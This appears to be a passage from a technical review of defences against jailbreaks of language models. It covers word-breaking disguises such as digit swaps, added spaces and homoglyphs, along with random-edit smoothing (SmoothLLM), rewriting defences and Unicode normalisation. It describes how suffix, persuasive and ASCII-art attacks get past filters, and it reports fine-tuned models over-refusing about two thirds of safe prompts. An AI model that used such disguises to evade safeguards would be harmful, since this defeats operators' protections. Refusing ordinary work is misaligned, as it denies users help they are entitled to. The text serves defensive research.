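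Comparison with untuned models supports the view that models learn to refuse late in training. In three models, the average gap on the same 50 requests was between 1.6 and 2.6 before instruction and safety training, and between 9.0 and 15.7 afterwards. In the trained models, roughly the final 30 per cent of the layers (the successive stages of computation) produced most of the push towards refusal, and the broken words weakened the signal reaching those layers.

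### What public safety data contain

Li and colleagues suspected that models fail to refuse broken text because nobody trains them to. They searched 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and BeaverTails) for prompts with digits in place of letters, spaces inside words, or capitals scattered through words. They report finding none that had been deliberately broken.

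The detector could have returned zero because it missed cases, so the team also tested it on 270 prompts they had deliberately altered. It found all of those with digits and 99 per cent of those with mixed capitals. It found every prompt with ten added spaces, but only 53 per cent of those with six and 30 per cent of those with three.

Li and colleagues argue that the missed cases don't matter, because attacks that work reliably use at least ten spaces. But their own leading example used only eight, which took the gap on Qwen 3 4B from 23 to −5. The search therefore shows that heavily broken prompts are very rare in these datasets, but is weaker evidence about lightly broken ones.

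The detector raised one false alarm on 500 ordinary prompts, triggered by an acronym. At that rate, it would have raised about 60 in 30,000 examples, so the count of zero presumably excludes accidental hits.

More importantly, the three datasets are stand-ins for the tested models' actual safety-training data. The companies behind the models have not published all of that data, which may well include broken text, and even a perfect search of public data couldn't rule that out.

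The study's evidence that models understand the broken text is also weaker than its account suggests. Given 20 dangerous words with spaces inside them, the five models identified between 30 and 60 per cent. The test did not include the intact words for comparison. Llama 3.1 8B identified 45 per cent, yet it could repeat 92 per cent of oddly split words in the test by Zheng and colleagues. The tasks differ, but added spaces probably make a word harder to recognise than a new split does. In a whole request, the surrounding words help the model guess the word.

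### Restoring the text or reasoning first

If broken words make a model stop refusing, repairing the words should make it refuse again. Li and colleagues tested this by restoring altered prompts to standard text before the model received them. The table shows the share of flipped cases in which the model refused again.

| Model | Digits for letters | Odd capitals | Added spaces | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
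| Llama 3.1 8B | 100%* | 100% | 0%* | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% | 80% | 0% | 44% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 77% | 75% | 0% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 80% | 33%* | 45% |

Results marked with an asterisk are based on three cases or fewer and should carry almost no weight. The broad contrast is still clear. A fixed rule can turn "b0ok" back into "book", but removing the space from "bo ok" requires knowing which spaces belong in the sentence. A successful repair is good evidence that the altered form, not the meaning, had prevented the refusal.

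Letting the model reason before it answers is another way to repair the text. Qwen 3 4B has an optional thinking mode, and switching it on cut the number of successful attacks from 11 to 3 on 200 altered requests, or from 5.5 to 1.5 per cent. In Li and colleagues' examples, the model writes the broken word out in full while reasoning and then refuses. To take a harmless example, if a prompt contained "gar d3n ing", the reasoning would contain "gardening". This may work because models write in standard tokens, so the reasoning puts the request back into the form that safety training covered.

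The same idea worked less consistently on models without a thinking mode. Li and colleagues told two such models to analyse each of 50 altered requests before answering. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 36 to 62 per cent, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 70 to 64 per cent. That drop is only three requests, which could easily be chance, so the Llama result is best read as no improvement. Asking a model to analyse a prompt evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal.

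### Training on varied splits

The more direct remedy is to train the model on many splits of the same text. Provilkov and colleagues introduced BPE-dropout to do this in translation, and *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on language models under random and adversarial splits.

Steger and colleagues started from StochasTok, an existing method that picks a token at random, replaces it with two smaller ones from the vocabulary, and repeats. A parameter α sets the number of splits as a proportion of the original tokens, so α = 0.1 means one split for every ten tokens. The method can't produce every possible split. For example, if "re", "vol" and "ution" are tokens but "revol" and "volution" are not, repeated two-way splits can't turn "revolution" into those three pieces. StochasTok is also more likely to produce some splits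 than others, so Steger and colleagues built two alternatives. One chooses with equal probability among all the ways to split each token into a given number of pieces. The other, Uniform-K, chooses with equal probability among all the splits of the whole text at a given distance from the standard one.

The main experiment fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on simple word questions, such as which of four words ends in "o". Each of the 10,000 training questions appeared in ten random token splits. The table compares the model's accuracy on standard prompts and on randomly split ones.

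| Splits used in fine-tuning | Standard prompts | Randomly split prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| StochasTok, α = 0.1 | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Uniform-K, α = 0.1 | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| StochasTok, α = 1 | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| Uniform-K, α = 1 | 94.8% | 97.6% |

Training on varied splits nearly removed the weakness to random splitting, without reducing performance on standard prompts or adding computation when the model is in use. Evenly drawn splits (Uniform-K) helped more when there were few of them. They also helped against splits chosen to produce wrong answers. Those splits cut the normally trained model's accuracy from 94 to 6.1 per cent, while the model trained with Uniform-K still scored 69.6 per cent.

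The effect of token splits is easy to see in spelling questions, because the split determines how directly the model can use the letters. On six more general benchmarks, random splitting lowered the scores of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with no special training by only about 2 to 7 points. Putting ten oddly split examples in the prompt recovered part of that loss on most of the benchmarks, but the effect was much weaker than that of fine-tuning.

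Steger and colleagues also prove a bound for a simplified model with one layer. If an attacker can use any split up to distance k, the expected worst-case change in the output is at most

γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d / (d − 1))² · C₁C₂ · √k

Here ‖W‖ is the size of the weights that turn tokens into vectors, d is the length of those vectors, and C₁C₂ reflects how strongly the next stage can amplify a change. The bound grows with the square root of the distance. It depends on training only through the weights, so it doesn't prove that training on varied splits helps. For evidence of that, the team measured the model's internal vectors for different splits of the same word and found them closer together after such training.

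The study measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, not refusals. Its advice to generally use varied token splits in fine-tuning is well supported for accuracy. For safety, the advice is a reasonable hypothesis, but the closest test of it gave poor results.

Li and colleagues ran that test. They altered the text of half of the harmful prompts in their training data and paired them with refusals. They fine-tuned five models with small add-on sets of weights, then attacked each with random character changes, allowing 200 attempts on each of 200 requests. The table shows the results of training on example answers, along with the share of safe XSTest prompts each model refused.

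| Model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Safe prompts refused, before | Safe prompts refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.0% | 30.5% | 11.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.0% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.5% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 66.8% |

Only Llama and Gemma became much harder to attack, and both then refused two thirds of the safe prompts. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points is much smaller than the disagreement between the automated judges, though Li and colleagues count it as a third success. Training on pairs of better and worse answers left the refusal rate on safe prompts about the same, but did not reliably stop the attacks. On Mistral, four runs that differed only in their random seed gave attack success rates from 20 to 37 per cent.

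The large number of refusal examples in training, whatever their spelling, seems to explain most of both the excessive refusals and the improved resistance to added spaces. Llama trained on unaltered prompts refused 67.6 per cent of safe prompts, and its resistance improved almost as much as it did with altered prompts. This suggests that the excessive refusals don't come mainly from a model learning to refuse all broken text.

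The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of varied splits alone, because it changed the spelling of prompts as well as their tokens, and altered only the harmful prompts. A safety experiment closer to the method of Steger and colleagues would keep the text fixed, vary the splits of both harmful and harmless prompts, and count refusals on each.

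## Random edits, rewriting and voting

Retokenisation doesn't change the user's characters, and about half of the suffixes that Jain and colleagues tested on Vicuna and Guanaco still worked against it. A stronger defence changes the text itself. But a single random change may miss the part of a jailbreak that makes it work, or alter a word that a harmless request needs. Some defences therefore use smoothing, which means altering several copies of the prompt, running the model on each and combining the results.

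### How SmoothLLM works

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, introduced the best-known version. The defender chooses a number of copies N and a percentage q, and the system then handles each prompt as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Alter q per cent of the characters in each copy at random.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Have a judge label each answer as jailbroken or safe.
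5. Take a vote. The result is "jailbroken" if more than half of the answers have that label, and "safe" otherwise.
6. Return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the vote.

The alterations can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it starts. "What is the capital of Peru?" has 28 characters, so at q = 10 the system alters two of them. A swap replaces scattered characters ("What iK the capital of Pe%u?"), a patch replaces neighbouring ones ("What is the caK%tal of Peru?"), and an insertion adds new ones ("What isK the capi%tal of Peru?"). The new characters come from a set of 100 letters, digits, symbols and spaces.

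In step 6, the system returns a jailbroken answer if most of the copies are jailbroken. The judge that Robey and colleagues used for suffix attacks only checks for stock refusal phrases, so it would also label "The capital of Peru is Lima" as jailbroken. With such a judge, the vote decides between refusing and answering, and refusing whenever most copies are labelled jailbroken would block harmless answers too. A defender whose judge can recognise harm could refuse in that case, which would seem safer.

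### Results against suffixes and persuasive prompts

On AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, suffixes from the GCG optimiser succeeded 98 per cent of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. SmoothLLM with swaps and more than six copies brought both rates below 1 per cent. Just two copies at q = 10 cut the rate to 13.9 per cent on Vicuna and 3.1 per cent on Llama 2. (Two copies do well partly because a tie counts as safe, so the attack has to succeed on both.)

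Some of the remaining successes are probably not real jailbreaks. When swaps garble the request as well as the suffix, the model may reply that the question makes no sense, and this judge counts that reply as a jailbreak. Robey and colleagues found that this could make the measured success rate rise with q when there were few copies.

They also compared defences on JailbreakBench, a newer set of requests, using ten copies and q = 5. The perplexity filter in the table rejects improbable-looking text. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

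| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PAIR | None | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81 | 4 | 15 | 43 |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 |

SmoothLLM does no better than the filter against suffixes, and the filter needs far less computation. It does better than the filter against PAIR, whose prompts are readable and persuasive, but nearly half of those attacks still work on Vicuna.

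The paper's headline results look better than those in this table. For example, SmoothLLM reduces PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29 in the headline results, but by a factor of about six in the table. For the headline figures, Robey and colleagues tried many combinations of N and q and reported the best one. A defender has to choose the settings before the attacks arrive, so the table's fixed settings are a better guide.

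SmoothLLM did less well in a later test. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025) ran it with ten copies and 10 per cent swaps. It cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 97.3 to 2.7 per cent, but cut a random-search attack's success only from 94.7 to 57.3 per cent. Robey and colleagues had reported near-zero success for an attack from the same source. The two teams (which share several members) used different requests and settings, so it's hard to say which difference explains the gap. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version of *SmoothLLM*, Robey and colleagues claimed "improved robustness", where they had claimed the state of the art in the preprint.

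### What the copies cost

SmoothLLM multiplies the number of model calls by N, and the judge has to label N answers. A defender can run the copies in parallel, so the delay grows much less than the computation. Robey and colleagues measured 3.7 seconds per prompt on Vicuna with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten. Ji and colleagues found that ten copies raised the average time from 0.71 to 7.76 seconds on one graphics processor, and from 0.24 to 0.62 seconds on four.

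Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs about 256,000 model calls to make one suffix, while the defence needs at most about 20 to stop it. This comparison makes the defence look more efficient than it is, because an attacker can reuse a suffix, while the defence has to make new calls for every prompt from every user. With ten copies, the defence has used as many calls as the attacker after 25,600 prompts, nearly all of them from honest users.

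Users also get worse answers, because the system returns an answer to a damaged copy of the question. Robey and colleagues highlight PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question. With patches, q = 5 and 20 copies, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent and Vicuna's from 77.4 to 71.9. Swaps gave the best results against suffixes but do more damage. With swaps, ten copies and the same q, Llama 2 scored 62.1 per cent and Vicuna 66.1.

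On OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, swaps at those settings lowered both models' accuracy from about 33 to 23.2 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The paper calls the defended and undefended scores on this test "particularly close", which is hard to accept. Ji and colleagues also found a large loss with 10 per cent swaps, which cut Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval, the benchmark of ordinary instructions, from 86.9 to 58.7 per cent.

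To remedy this, Robey and colleagues suggest using the altered copies only for the vote, then answering the original prompt. In their tests, this variant stopped about as many attacks as the standard version and restored performance on a test of instruction following. But the paper states the rule backwards, with the system answering the original prompt when the vote is "safe". If the model refused the altered copies of an attack, the system would run the undamaged attack and return its result. The reported figures make sense only if the system answers the original prompt when every copy got an answer, and otherwise returns a refusal. Anyone building this variant should check which rule the code follows.

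### The guarantee and its assumption

Robey and colleagues prove how often SmoothLLM should work against a k-unstable suffix. A suffix is k-unstable if the attack fails when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed and succeeds otherwise. Calculating the defence's chance of success is then a counting problem.

Suppose a prompt has m characters, of which s belong to the suffix, and the defence swaps M characters in each copy. The number X that fall in the suffix varies by chance:

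P(X = i) = C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The probability α that a single copy is safe is roughly the probability that X is at least k. (It is slightly lower, because one replacement in 100 happens to match the original character.) The vote comes out safe if at least half of the copies are safe:

P(success) = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2, rounded up, to N

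The formula printed in *SmoothLLM* mistakenly has C(M, i) in place of C(s, i), which changes the results greatly. In the example below, the printed formula would give an α under 1 in 10,000 for every k.

A vote amplifies whichever result is already more common. Adding enough copies therefore brings the defence's success as close to certain as the defender likes if α is above one half, but eventually makes failure nearly certain if α is below one half.

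The calculation is sound, but it depends on k, which the defender doesn't know. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that alter or filter prompts, separates those that only report test results from those whose guarantee has a precise precondition, which somebody can check.

### Success that decays with the number of edits

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, made that check. They took 500 harmful requests, built GCG and PAIR attacks against Llama 2 and Vicuna, and measured how often the attacks still worked after i random character changes. Success didn't drop to zero at some threshold. It decayed roughly along a curve:

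success(i) ≈ a × e^(−b·i) + c

For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with swaps, the fitted values were a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013. Kumarappan and Mehrotra explain the curve's shape by assuming that a few characters are critical and that each edit has the same chance of hitting one. If so, b = 0.376 means an edit breaks a working suffix about 31 per cent of the time. The decay was slower with patches (b = 0.112), perhaps because neighbouring characters often belong to the same token.

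The constant c is the attack success rate that remains however many edits are made. It was 0.043 for patches, so according to this curve, larger patches could not reduce the risk below 4.3 per cent. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher value, which fits an attack that works through meaning. Some of the remaining success may come from the judge's errors, and 1.3 per cent of 500 requests is only six or seven.

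The original assumption, that k changes always stop an attack, makes the defence look safer than it is. Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe the assumption as "overly conservative", but it is the opposite in the respect that matters most.

They replace the assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the attack still works with probability at most ε. The chance that one copy is safe then has a lower bound:

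α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(X ≥ k)

### How many copies the example needs

To show how to use the bound, Kumarappan and Mehrotra imagine an organisation that wants a 95 per cent chance of stopping GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts a residual risk of ε = 0.05. The fitted curve reaches 0.05 at 5.49 edits, so k is 6. The prompt has 240 characters, the suffix has 100, and the defence swaps 10 per cent of the prompt (24 characters). They conclude that ten copies are "typically sufficient" and give this as the number the organisation needs.

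Working through the numbers gives a much smaller answer. On average, 10 of the 24 swaps fall in the suffix, and the chance of at least 6 is 0.978. Multiplying by 0.95 gives 0.929 for one copy. The voting formula gives the rest:

| Copies | Guaranteed chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.929 |
| 2 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.986 |
| 10 | 0.99998 |

Two copies exceed the target if ties count as safe, and three exceed it without that rule. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also give a tighter bound, which accounts for attacks that fail after fewer than six edits. It raises the single-copy figure to 0.9496, so one altered copy without a vote would almost meet the target.

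The result of two or three copies depends on an assumed risk of 0.05, which the fitted curve doesn't justify, so it isn't a recommendation to deploy that many. At zero edits, the curve gives a success rate of only about 0.31, so most of the 500 attacks apparently never worked on Llama 2. After six edits, it gives 0.044. The remaining risk among attacks that worked without edits is therefore about 0.14. With that value, the single-copy bound falls to 0.84. Three copies give 0.93 and five give 0.97.

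### Why an average risk can't protect every prompt

ε is defined for one suffix and the random copies made from it, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from success averaged over many prompts. Correcting the average would not solve this deeper problem, because very different results on individual prompts can produce the same average.

Suppose every suffix survives alteration in 5 per cent of its copies. With ten copies, an attack wins the vote only if the suffix survives in six or more, which happens about 3 times in a million. Now suppose instead that one suffix in 20 always survives and the rest never do. The average survival rate is still 5 per cent, but voting doesn't help, because every copy of the robust suffix succeeds. The defence fails on 5 per cent of attacks, however much computation it uses to test more copies.

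The voting formula treats the copies as independent draws with a known probability. This is reasonable for copies of one prompt if the defender knows that prompt's probability, but an average over prompts doesn't provide it. For the robust suffix, the true value of ε is 1, and an attacker who finds such a suffix can keep using it.

The averages can't show that the original assumption was wrong for individual suffixes. If each suffix had its own sharp threshold, some at two edits and others at twelve, the average would still decline smoothly. To find out whether individual suffixes have sharp thresholds, an experimenter would have to alter each one many times and report the spread. The results would still cover only the suffixes tested, and attackers can make new ones.

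A guarantee for a single prompt has to consider the worst case, which *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to do. It defines a smoothed score as the probability that the model does not begin its answer with "sure", averaged over random alterations of a prompt. It then calculates how low that score could fall for any other prompt within a distance d. The calculation resembles a knapsack problem. The first prompt's score fixes the total amount of safe behaviour, and the worst case assigns that amount to the altered copies that count least towards the attacked prompt's score.

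This method does not assume that attacks are brittle, but it covers only attacks within the distance d. Its threshold is also demanding, since for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the average probability of avoiding "sure" has to stay above 0.99997.

Deleting text can give another kind of guarantee. *Breaking the Assumptions* describes a filter that removes up to d tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and checks what is left after each removal. If the attacker's suffix is no longer than d tokens, one of the shortened prompts is the bare request. The original work reported certified accuracies of 92 and 99 per cent for two versions of the filter. However, each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. When Ji and colleagues used the target model as the filter, with 20 checks per prompt, it wrongly flagged between 17.5 and 27.3 per cent of harmless instructions.

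### Disguises with characters to spare

The k-unstable assumption suits an optimised suffix, because the suffix was not optimised to survive damage. The assumption fits poorly when a word is drawn in large letters made of small characters, because the drawing contains more characters than a reader needs. If 30 characters form one letter and the defence changes three of them, the letter is still easy to make out.

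In the guarantee, such a disguise has a large k. Suppose a drawing takes up 100 of the 240 characters in the worked example and becomes unreadable only after 40 of them change. The defence swaps only 24 characters, so P(X ≥ k) and the guarantee are both zero.

The vote can then help the attacker. If a disguised request gets a harmful answer from 80 per cent of the altered copies, a majority vote over ten copies gives a harmful answer about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a single copy.

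Raising q until the drawing breaks wouldn't work either, because a harmless prompt would become unreadable long before the disguised word did. Ordinary writing has much less redundancy than a drawing of this kind, and Vicuna and Llama 2 already lost a good deal of accuracy at 5 per cent.

### Having another model rewrite the prompt

Random edits damage honest requests because they ignore meaning. A rewriter can, in principle, keep the meaning and change everything else. Jain and colleagues tested this on suffix attacks by having GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt, in at most 100 tokens, before the target model received it. The table shows the attack success rates.

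| Model | Suffix attack | Suffix attack, paraphrased | Plain request, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Guanaco | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Alpaca | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The results differ so much because the models differ in how often they answer harmful requests without any attack, as the last column shows. Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco, so they answered harmful requests about as often as they did without the suffix. Alpaca answered 95 per cent of these requests without any attack, so paraphrasing could restore very few refusals.

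Alpaca's rate fell slightly below the plain rate because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt, and its refusal became the new prompt. This gives the defence a second safeguard, though it depends on the rewriter's training. On Vicuna, successful attacks fell from 74 to 5, and no failed attack became a success.

Rewording prompts with GPT-3.5 lowered quality on AlpacaEval by about 10 per cent for Vicuna and Alpaca, and about 15 per cent for Guanaco. One cause was that GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues expected rewording to do more damage to prompts that teach a task through worked examples. The 100-token limit would also cut many long prompts short.

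For these reasons, they recommend rewriting only the prompts that a detector flags. A false alarm then gives the user a somewhat worse response instead of a refusal, and most people's prompts pass through unchanged. The rewriter is itself a language model, so an attacker who knows enough about it can attack it too.

### Voting over rewritten copies

Ji and colleagues combine rewriting with voting in a defence called SemanticSmooth. It follows the same steps as SmoothLLM, but the target model rewrites each of the ten copies instead of a random process swapping characters. There are seven kinds of rewrite:

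- correct the spelling and grammar
- put the verbs in the past tense
- replace nouns and verbs with similar words
- translate the prompt into French
- summarise it
- paraphrase it
- lay it out with headings and lists

Some of these rewrites suit particular attacks. Correcting the spelling changes much of a gibberish suffix but almost none of a well-written persuasive prompt. A summary might remove the fictional story around a request, although the summary in the paper's own example keeps it. The rewrites can also damage harmless prompts. The past-tense rewrite turned an instruction to write a film review into "Wrote a detailed review", and the summary dropped the user's requirement that the review be in English.

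To choose between rewrites, Ji and colleagues trained a small model on jailbreak prompts and honest instructions. The model earned a reward when a rewritten attack led to a refusal or a rewritten honest prompt led to a correct answer. For each new prompt, it gives every rewrite a probability, and the system draws ten rewrites using these probabilities.

The table compares the defences on Vicuna, using attack prompts written for the undefended model. "Random search" is the attack on which the two SmoothLLM studies disagree. The times are for one graphics processor.

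| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Random search | AlpacaEval | PIQA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 86.9% | 68.4% | 0.7 |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 2.7% | 50.0% | 57.3% | 58.7% | 25.6% | 7.8 |
| One paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 22.7% | 42.0% | 56.0% | 72.2% | 34.8% | 1.7 |
| Vote over paraphrases | 15.3% | 44.0% | 52.7% | 76.0% | 49.6% | 48.5 |
| Vote over summaries | 5.3% | 26.7% | 32.0% | 63.1% | 58.4% | 43.8 |
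| Vote over a random mix | 8.7% | 46.7% | 47.3% | 68.2% | 56.9% | 50.2 |
| Vote over a learned mix | 4.0% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 51.4 |

The learned mix gives the best balance in the table, with less than a quarter of PAIR attacks succeeding and almost no loss on ordinary tasks. On GPT-3.5, it cut PAIR's success rate from 76.0 to 6.7 per cent, while the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 94.8 to 87.3. Llama 2 lost more usefulness, which Ji and colleagues attribute to its weaker grasp of the rewriting instructions.

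Voting seems to add little to paraphrasing as a defense against persuasive attacks. Ten paraphrases and a vote stopped slightly fewer PAIR attacks than a single paraphrase did. The two tests also used different models, since Vicuna wrote the ten paraphrases and GPT-3.5 wrote the single one. Still, there is good reason to expect this result, because all ten paraphrases keep the persuasive meaning and so tend to succeed or fail together. A vote helps only when the copies of an attack fail most of the time.

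Most of the improvement comes from choosing the right rewrite. The learned mix beats every fixed rewrite on both safety and usefulness, presumably because the selection model picks mild changes for harmless prompts and drastic ones for attacks. In effect, the model has learned to recognise attacks, so its results on unfamiliar ones are the most informative. Its training included GCG and PAIR prompts but not the random-search attack, yet it cut that attack's success rate from 94.7 to 28.7 per cent.

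Ji and colleagues also examined how paraphrasing changes gibberish suffixes. They categorised 100 GCG prompts paraphrased by Vicuna and found that only 17 had lost the suffix. In the other 83, Vicuna had turned the gibberish into readable instructions, such as a request for a cheerful tone or a particular output format.

These readings had some basis in the suffixes. Human evaluators saw one of Vicuna's answers and two paraphrased prompts for the same request, each from a different suffix. They picked the prompt behind the answer 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. So at least some suffixes seem to carry a meaning that the model can put into words and a paraphrase can preserve, which may be why some suffix attacks survive rewriting.

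The attacks in the table used fixed prompts that did not adapt to the defence. When Ji and colleagues ran PAIR, which can adapt, directly against the defended Vicuna, 36.0 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 74.7 per cent in the matching test without a defence. The learned mix therefore roughly halved PAIR's success rate, whereas it cut that of the fixed prompts by about three quarters.

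SemanticSmooth is also slow. On one processor, it took 51.4 seconds per prompt, about 70 times as long as the undefended model. On four, it took 3.4 seconds. Four processors alone can't make it fifteen times faster, so the faster version presumably also handled many copies at once. Each prompt still needs ten rewrites, ten answers and ten judgements, so the total computation remains large.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) makes random edits to the prompt, then tries to repair the damage instead of avoiding such edits. It claims both a guarantee and a better balance between harmlessness and helpfulness. If the repair step restores the disguises on disguised words along with the honest text, it will undo the defence.

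## Restoring altered characters to standard forms

Random edits and paraphrases alter a whole prompt, whether or not it contains a disguise. A defender can instead replace only particular kinds of altered character with standard ones. A disguised word then reaches the filter and the model in its usual spelling, which the filter is more likely to recognise and the model's refusal training is more likely to cover. Most prompts in plain English pass through unchanged.

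The Unicode rules weren't written for language model prompts, but they suggest this order:

1. Keep a copy of the raw text.
2. Remove invisible characters, or flag them.
3. Apply a Unicode normalisation form, which replaces variants of a character with one standard form.
4. Replace homoglyphs, using a separate table.
5. Undo simple substitutions, such as digits for letters, and close up spaces added inside words.
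6. Give the same restored text to the filter and the model.

### One word through the steps

Suppose a user writes "garden" with a full-width "ｇ", a Cyrillic "а", an invisible zero-width space after the "r", a "3" for the "e" and an ordinary space before the "n". Full-width letters are as wide as Chinese characters and exist for East Asian typesetting. In the table, [ZWSP] marks the zero-width space.

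| Step | Text afterwards | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | ｇаr[ZWSP]d3 n | |
| Remove invisible characters | ｇаrd3 n | zero-width space gone |
| Normalise | gаrd3 n | full-width "ｇ" now ordinary |
| Replace homoglyphs | gard3 n | Cyrillic "а" now Latin |
| Undo substitutions | garde n | "3" now "e" |
| Close up spaces | garden | space gone |

The normalised text looks the same as the text in the row below, but its second letter is still Cyrillic, so a filter that applied only normalisation would miss the word.

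### What normalisation changes

Unicode often has several ways to write basically the same character. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences, such as "Ç" as one character and "C" followed by a combining cedilla, should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalence is weaker and covers variants that may look different, such as full-width "ｇ" and ordinary "g".

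There are four normalisation forms:

| Form | Equivalence it removes | Accented letters afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | canonical | letter and accent apart |
| NFC | canonical | combined where possible |
| NFKD | canonical and compatibility | letter and accent apart |
| NFKC | canonical and compatibility | combined where possible |

A program produces any of the four Unicode normalization forms by breaking characters into their parts and sorting the accents into a fixed order. For NFC and NFKC, it then recombines the parts. NFC leaves the full-width "ｇ" unchanged, so a defender needs NFKC or NFKD to restore it to an ordinary "g". NFKC also splits the ligature "ﬁ" into two letters and turns the single-character Roman numeral "Ⅳ" into "IV".

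NFKC doesn't change the Cyrillic "а", because Unicode treats it as a separate letter rather than a variant of the Latin "a". It also leaves the "3" and the ordinary space unchanged, because no normalisation form alters the 128 ASCII characters.

Restoring characters to their standard forms doesn't change a letter drawn out of other characters. If someone draws a large "L" as a column of # signs with a short row at the bottom, every # is already in its standard form. The homoglyph table doesn't help either, because it replaces individual characters, not the shape they form together.

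### Look-alikes need their own table

The Consortium publishes a table of confusable characters, which gives each one a prototype, the character or characters that it resembles. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) explains how to use it to compute a string's "skeleton". In the simplest case, for text that runs from left to right, a program does the following:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
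2. Delete characters that Unicode marks as ignorable by default, which include most invisible ones.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Apply NFD again.

Two strings X and Y are confusable if skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y). By this test, "paypal" matches a version with Cyrillic "а"s.

The Consortium intends skeletons for comparison, not for display. In its worked example, the digit in "A1" becomes a lower-case "l", giving "Al". This is harmless when a filter compares a prompt's skeleton with those of blocklisted words. But if the prompt mentioned the A1 road, a model given the skeleton instead would receive the wrong road number.

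Text for the model therefore needs a narrower rule. One option is to replace Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes only in words that also contain Latin letters. That would repair "gаrden" and leave Russian sentences unchanged, but it would miss words written entirely in look-alikes. The Consortium gives the example of "scope", which passes a check for mixed scripts when all five letters are Cyrillic.

Replacing words made entirely of Cyrillic look-alikes would also damage real Russian. The word "сор", meaning litter, would become "cop". The Unicode Consortium warns that a general search for such words is likely to flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings, and suggests considering the context. For example, the Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" is reasonable in a Cyrillic domain name but suspicious before ".com". An all-Cyrillic "scope" is suspicious in an English sentence. Even there, flagging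 the word is safer than replacing it, since a learner may ask in English what "сор" means.

### Digits and spaces

Undoing digit substitutions is mostly guesswork. "3" often stands for "e", but "1" can stand for "i" or "l", and "MP3" is correct as it is. A cautious rule changes a string only if the result is a dictionary word and the original is not a known word or name. It would turn "gard3n" into "garden" but leave "MP3" unchanged.

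Li and colleagues found that added spaces are harder to repair. A lone "n" is a good sign of a broken word, but "a part" could be correct as written or a broken "apart".

Some authors use "normalisation" to mean more than Unicode normalisation. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, names input normalisation as a countermeasure to attacks that split words or encode characters. Unicode normalisation alone would not rejoin a word split with ordinary spaces, so a defender should check which steps a product's "normalisation" includes.

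### What goes wrong in another order

Deleting invisible characters after normalising can leave text that is no longer normalised. If someone puts a zero-width space between an "e" and a combining accent, normalisation can't join them. Deleting the space afterwards leaves a letter and a separate accent, which won't match the single character "é" on a filter's list. The Unicode Consortium warns that joining two normalised strings can also produce one that is not normalised. The skeleton procedure also deletes characters after normalising, so it has to run NFD again at the end.

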